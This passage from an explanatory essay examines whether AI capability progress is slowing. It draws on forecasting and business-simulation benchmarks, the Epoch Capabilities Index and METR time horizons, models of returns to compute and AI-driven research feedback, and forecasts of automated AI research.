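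These results show that AI was approaching the best human forecasters, but reaching their level would not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about what happens next. If scores level off at about the superforecasters' level while models continue to improve at other tasks, people were probably near the limit, but if scores keep improving, they were not. Small differences in accuracy can also matter more than they seem to. If an event's true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 40% does only 0.01 worse on the Brier score on average, but someone who pays 40 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if the event happens loses an average of 10 cents, a quarter of the stake.

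### Evidence from simulated businesses

Forecasting tests only one part of planning, while business simulations also test whether an agent can act sensibly over a long period. In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, run a simulated car company and compared it with 344 people. It beat the best human players on most measures of business performance, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a market collapse. Barak and Edelman would expect this result, but it comes from one older model in one game.

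Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, has a language model run a simulated vending machine for months. The model starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the single person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it assumed that an order had arrived when it had not. These runs failed because the models lost track of what they were doing, not because the market was unpredictable. Errors accumulate in the same way on other long tasks, which limits how well language models do on them.

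Later models did better on a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than either model made. Much of the difference could come from ordinary work, such as finding cheaper suppliers, negotiating and choosing products that sell. A planner can get much better at all of these without predicting any further ahead. The simulated market is far simpler than a real one, with no competitors who invent new products and no changes in the law, so the results are little evidence about strategy over decades.

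## Does capability improvement slow while compute keeps growing?

Someone who says that AI progress is slowing may mean that capability improves less with each added unit of compute, with each doubling of compute, with each dollar spent, or with each year. Some of these can be true while others are false.

### Four meanings of slowing

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A developer starts with one unit of compute, which costs $1 million, and uses five times as much each year. Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before.

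| Year | Compute | Spending | Points gained in the year | Points per added unit of compute | Points per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $3.6 million | 7.0 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 25 | $12.8 million | 7.0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 125 | $45.6 million | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The gains per added unit of compute and per dollar fall sharply, but the gains per tenfold increase and per year stay constant. At this pace, compute grows tenfold every 1.4 years. If it only doubled each year, tenfold growth would take 3.3 years, and the developer would gain 3 points a year instead of 7, even though each tenfold increase still added 10 points.

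Faster growth in compute can also hide falling returns. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the developer could still gain 7 points a year by multiplying its compute by 25 each year.

Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about output that follows a power law. With an exponent of 0.1, increasing compute fivefold every year raises output by 17% a year, although each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. They expected progress in many fields to slow once growth in computing power did. That growth might slow because of its cost, which in the example above would reach about $340 billion a year after ten years.

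### What the record shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Most of that rise came after early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. In an analysis from before the November record, it found a steady gain of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. From GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Claude Fable 5.2, the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. That rate depends heavily on one new model, so it may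 not last.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best models' horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year (*METR Time Horizons*). But METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its data cannot show whether growth has sped up or slowed since the best models reached that length.

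The index has risen roughly linearly while the horizon has grown exponentially. The two trends are compatible because, at 14 points a year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five index points. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the unit, as it does with Elo points and odds.

Neither measure shows yearly progress slowing. But both rely on tasks with clear right answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks where correctness is harder to check.

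### Why the record does not give the return to compute

Dividing the yearly gain by the growth in compute does not isolate the return to compute, because developers also improved their algorithms and data and let models use more computation on each problem.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of several of these trends. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other studies put the yearly improvement at threefold for training on text, and at 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process of making a model.

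The return to compute depends on which of these figures is right. Suppose each year the index rises by 14 points and training compute grows fivefold. If algorithms do not improve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, *effective compute* (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows fifteenfold, and each tenfold increase in it adds 12 points. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8 points.

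Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress may also be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of training on text improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest. Some better algorithms therefore seem to help only at large scale, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute.

Test-time compute is another complication. *The Price of Progress*, a separate study of benchmark prices by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the progress in the best scores came from models that cost more to run, even though the price of reaching a fixed score was falling fast.

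Compute figures for recent models are also poor. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce, and developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published it. Even a correct figure for the final training run would leave out most of the compute used to develop a model. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Measuring the return to compute would require a controlled experiment like the one with Hex programs, in which only the compute changes.

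### When better AI speeds up research

Progress could continue at the same pace despite falling returns to compute if better AI sped up research. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much further work an AI could do after putting its work into better hardware or algorithms. He considered evidence from human evolution, computer chess and the growth of computing power. Human ancestors became far more capable as their brains roughly tripled in size, with no sign that each further gain in ability took exponentially more brain. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence, though he considered the question open. As with Branwen's comparison of animal brains, accumulated culture may explain much of the gain.

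Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI, it gives the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency A as

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = L^λ · A^(−β).

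If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as algorithms improve. With β = 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate. To keep growth constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. The ratio λ/β, written r, is the *return to research*.

Now suppose that AI does part of the research, and that a 1% rise in A increases total research effort by φ%. Research effort is then proportional to A^φ, and replacing L with it makes the growth rate proportional to

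A^(λφ − β).

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which means λφ > β, or

r · φ > 1.

The table shows how long each successive tenfold improvement in efficiency takes for different values of r · φ, assuming β is 1 and the first improvement takes a year.

| Feedback strength r · φ | First tenfold improvement | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does not help) | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
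| 0.8 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 0.63 years | 0.40 years |

Even below the threshold, feedback turns a near standstill into a gradual slowdown. Above it, each tenfold improvement takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 2.7 years. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to end the acceleration.

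*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It adds that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In the equations above, doubling a constant number of researchers raises the growth rate but leaves the exponent unchanged. A sudden jump in the pace of progress therefore doesn't by itself show that the threshold has been crossed.

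### Estimates of the feedback

If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers the same chips could run, φ would be 1. Growth would then accelerate if r exceeded 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

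Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the work. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that the Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. On these estimates, growth accelerates if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

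To estimate how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Leading Claude models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though probably getting stronger.

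That conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
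| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even 9% per point would be enough. But the productivity figure could be much too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

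Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress.

### A shortage of compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five days, so research is slightly less than twice as fast.

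A simple way to include this in the growth model is to write research effort as

R = N^a · E^(1−a),

where N is the combined thinking of people and AI, E is compute for experiments, and a is between 0 and 1. If E stays fixed and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases N by φ%, it increases R by only aφ%. The condition for acceleration becomes

r · a · φ > 1.

With r = 1.5 and φ = 1, feedback would be strong enough without the shortage. If a is 0.5, the strength of the feedback falls to 0.75 and growth slows.

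Under this formula, enough thinking can still replace experiments. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, extra thinking eventually adds nothing, and the supply of experiments limits the speed of progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how well the two substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. Better algorithms could ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, unless the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the final training run.

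Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on research. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the effect of one index point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. The effect can reach the 15% threshold only if that share is at least half. No developer publishes the share, and the multiplier comes from older studies, but the calculation suggests that AI labour must become one of the largest research costs before feedback can sustain itself.

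Training compute may be a bottleneck too. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the developer gets more training compute.

Acceleration can also fade if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training involves two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that stage eventually needs no compute at all, overall efficiency no more than doubles.

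Revenue from better models may relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. This second feedback loop is slower, because companies have to build data centres and find the electricity to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measurements from inside the companies

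Much of the evidence on AI-assisted research comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning Claude does most of a task and a person approves the result. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia, and no part of the work was fully automated.

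Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the size, wording and framing of a survey on model use. It also noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Tests of AI systems working alone were less impressive. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. It estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions when they started from a highly optimised version. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit, which saves people work but leaves the fruit that is harder to reach. In September 2026, Naam also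 interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

METR's most detailed evidence came on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

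The finding applies to one company and to well-specified tasks. When METR added other companies' models, the increase fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was catching up. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is partly a judgement, and outsiders cannot check it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic removed material from the report and that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

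Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the twofold increase in the pace of progress. Exaggeration or time spent waiting for experiments may explain much of the difference. If AI does half of a project 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. METR nevertheless saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

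It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Other commentators think a single jump still fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. A little over a year of scores is not much evidence for deciding between the two, because a feedback loop only slightly above the threshold would at first look much like a constant faster pace.

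### Forecasts of slower progress

Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. His argument about reinforcement learning assumes that developers have already made most of the cheap increases in its compute. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable part of compute spending. Its author expects this slowdown but still has a median estimate of only three years until artificial general intelligence.

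Slower growth in compute would by itself reduce the yearly gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds about 10.5 index points a year, and that a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency adds about 7. If compute only doubled each year, it would add 4.5 points, and the total yearly gain would fall from about 17.5 points to 11.5. The loss would be larger if better algorithms depend on larger training runs, and smaller if AI speeds up research.

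In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions whether AI will become superhuman at everything soon after it automates AI research, because skills such as running a company need practice in the real world, where results arrive slowly. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while barely improving at work that nobody can check quickly.

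These forecasts assume that a model good at short tasks needs substantial extra training to become good at long ones. A year-long project gives one final result after a year, and a developer cannot run millions of such projects to train a model.

### Forecasts of continued or faster progress

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days from 17 hours in April 2026, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in June 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take until March 2028. Both dates assume the trend continues beyond the range METR can measure, and a model would complete tasks of that length only half the time.

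Forecasts have changed quickly. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

On 10 November 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project put METR's findings into their model, in an analysis they call highly preliminary. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone speeds progress up by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7. Globaia reports that all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. If the current pace holds, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but the forecasters' model gives four to five years'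 worth if each gain speeds up the next.

Their forecast requires an AI researcher that programs reliably and also matches the best people at choosing which experiments to run. Choosing experiments is a planning problem because each one uses scarce compute and its value may become clear only much later. When Epoch AI mapped the work of AI developers in June 2026, AI already led in writing code and launching training runs, but people still decided what to work on and how to divide the compute.

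Those who expect acceleration assume that AI will learn to make these choices too, or that running many more experiments will make up for worse choices. A research project also produces intermediate results, so an AI researcher can correct a bad plan partway through, and errors are less likely to accumulate. Such correction is most plausible for small, quick experiments. For a training run that takes months and a large part of a company's chips, the choice has to be right on the first or second try.
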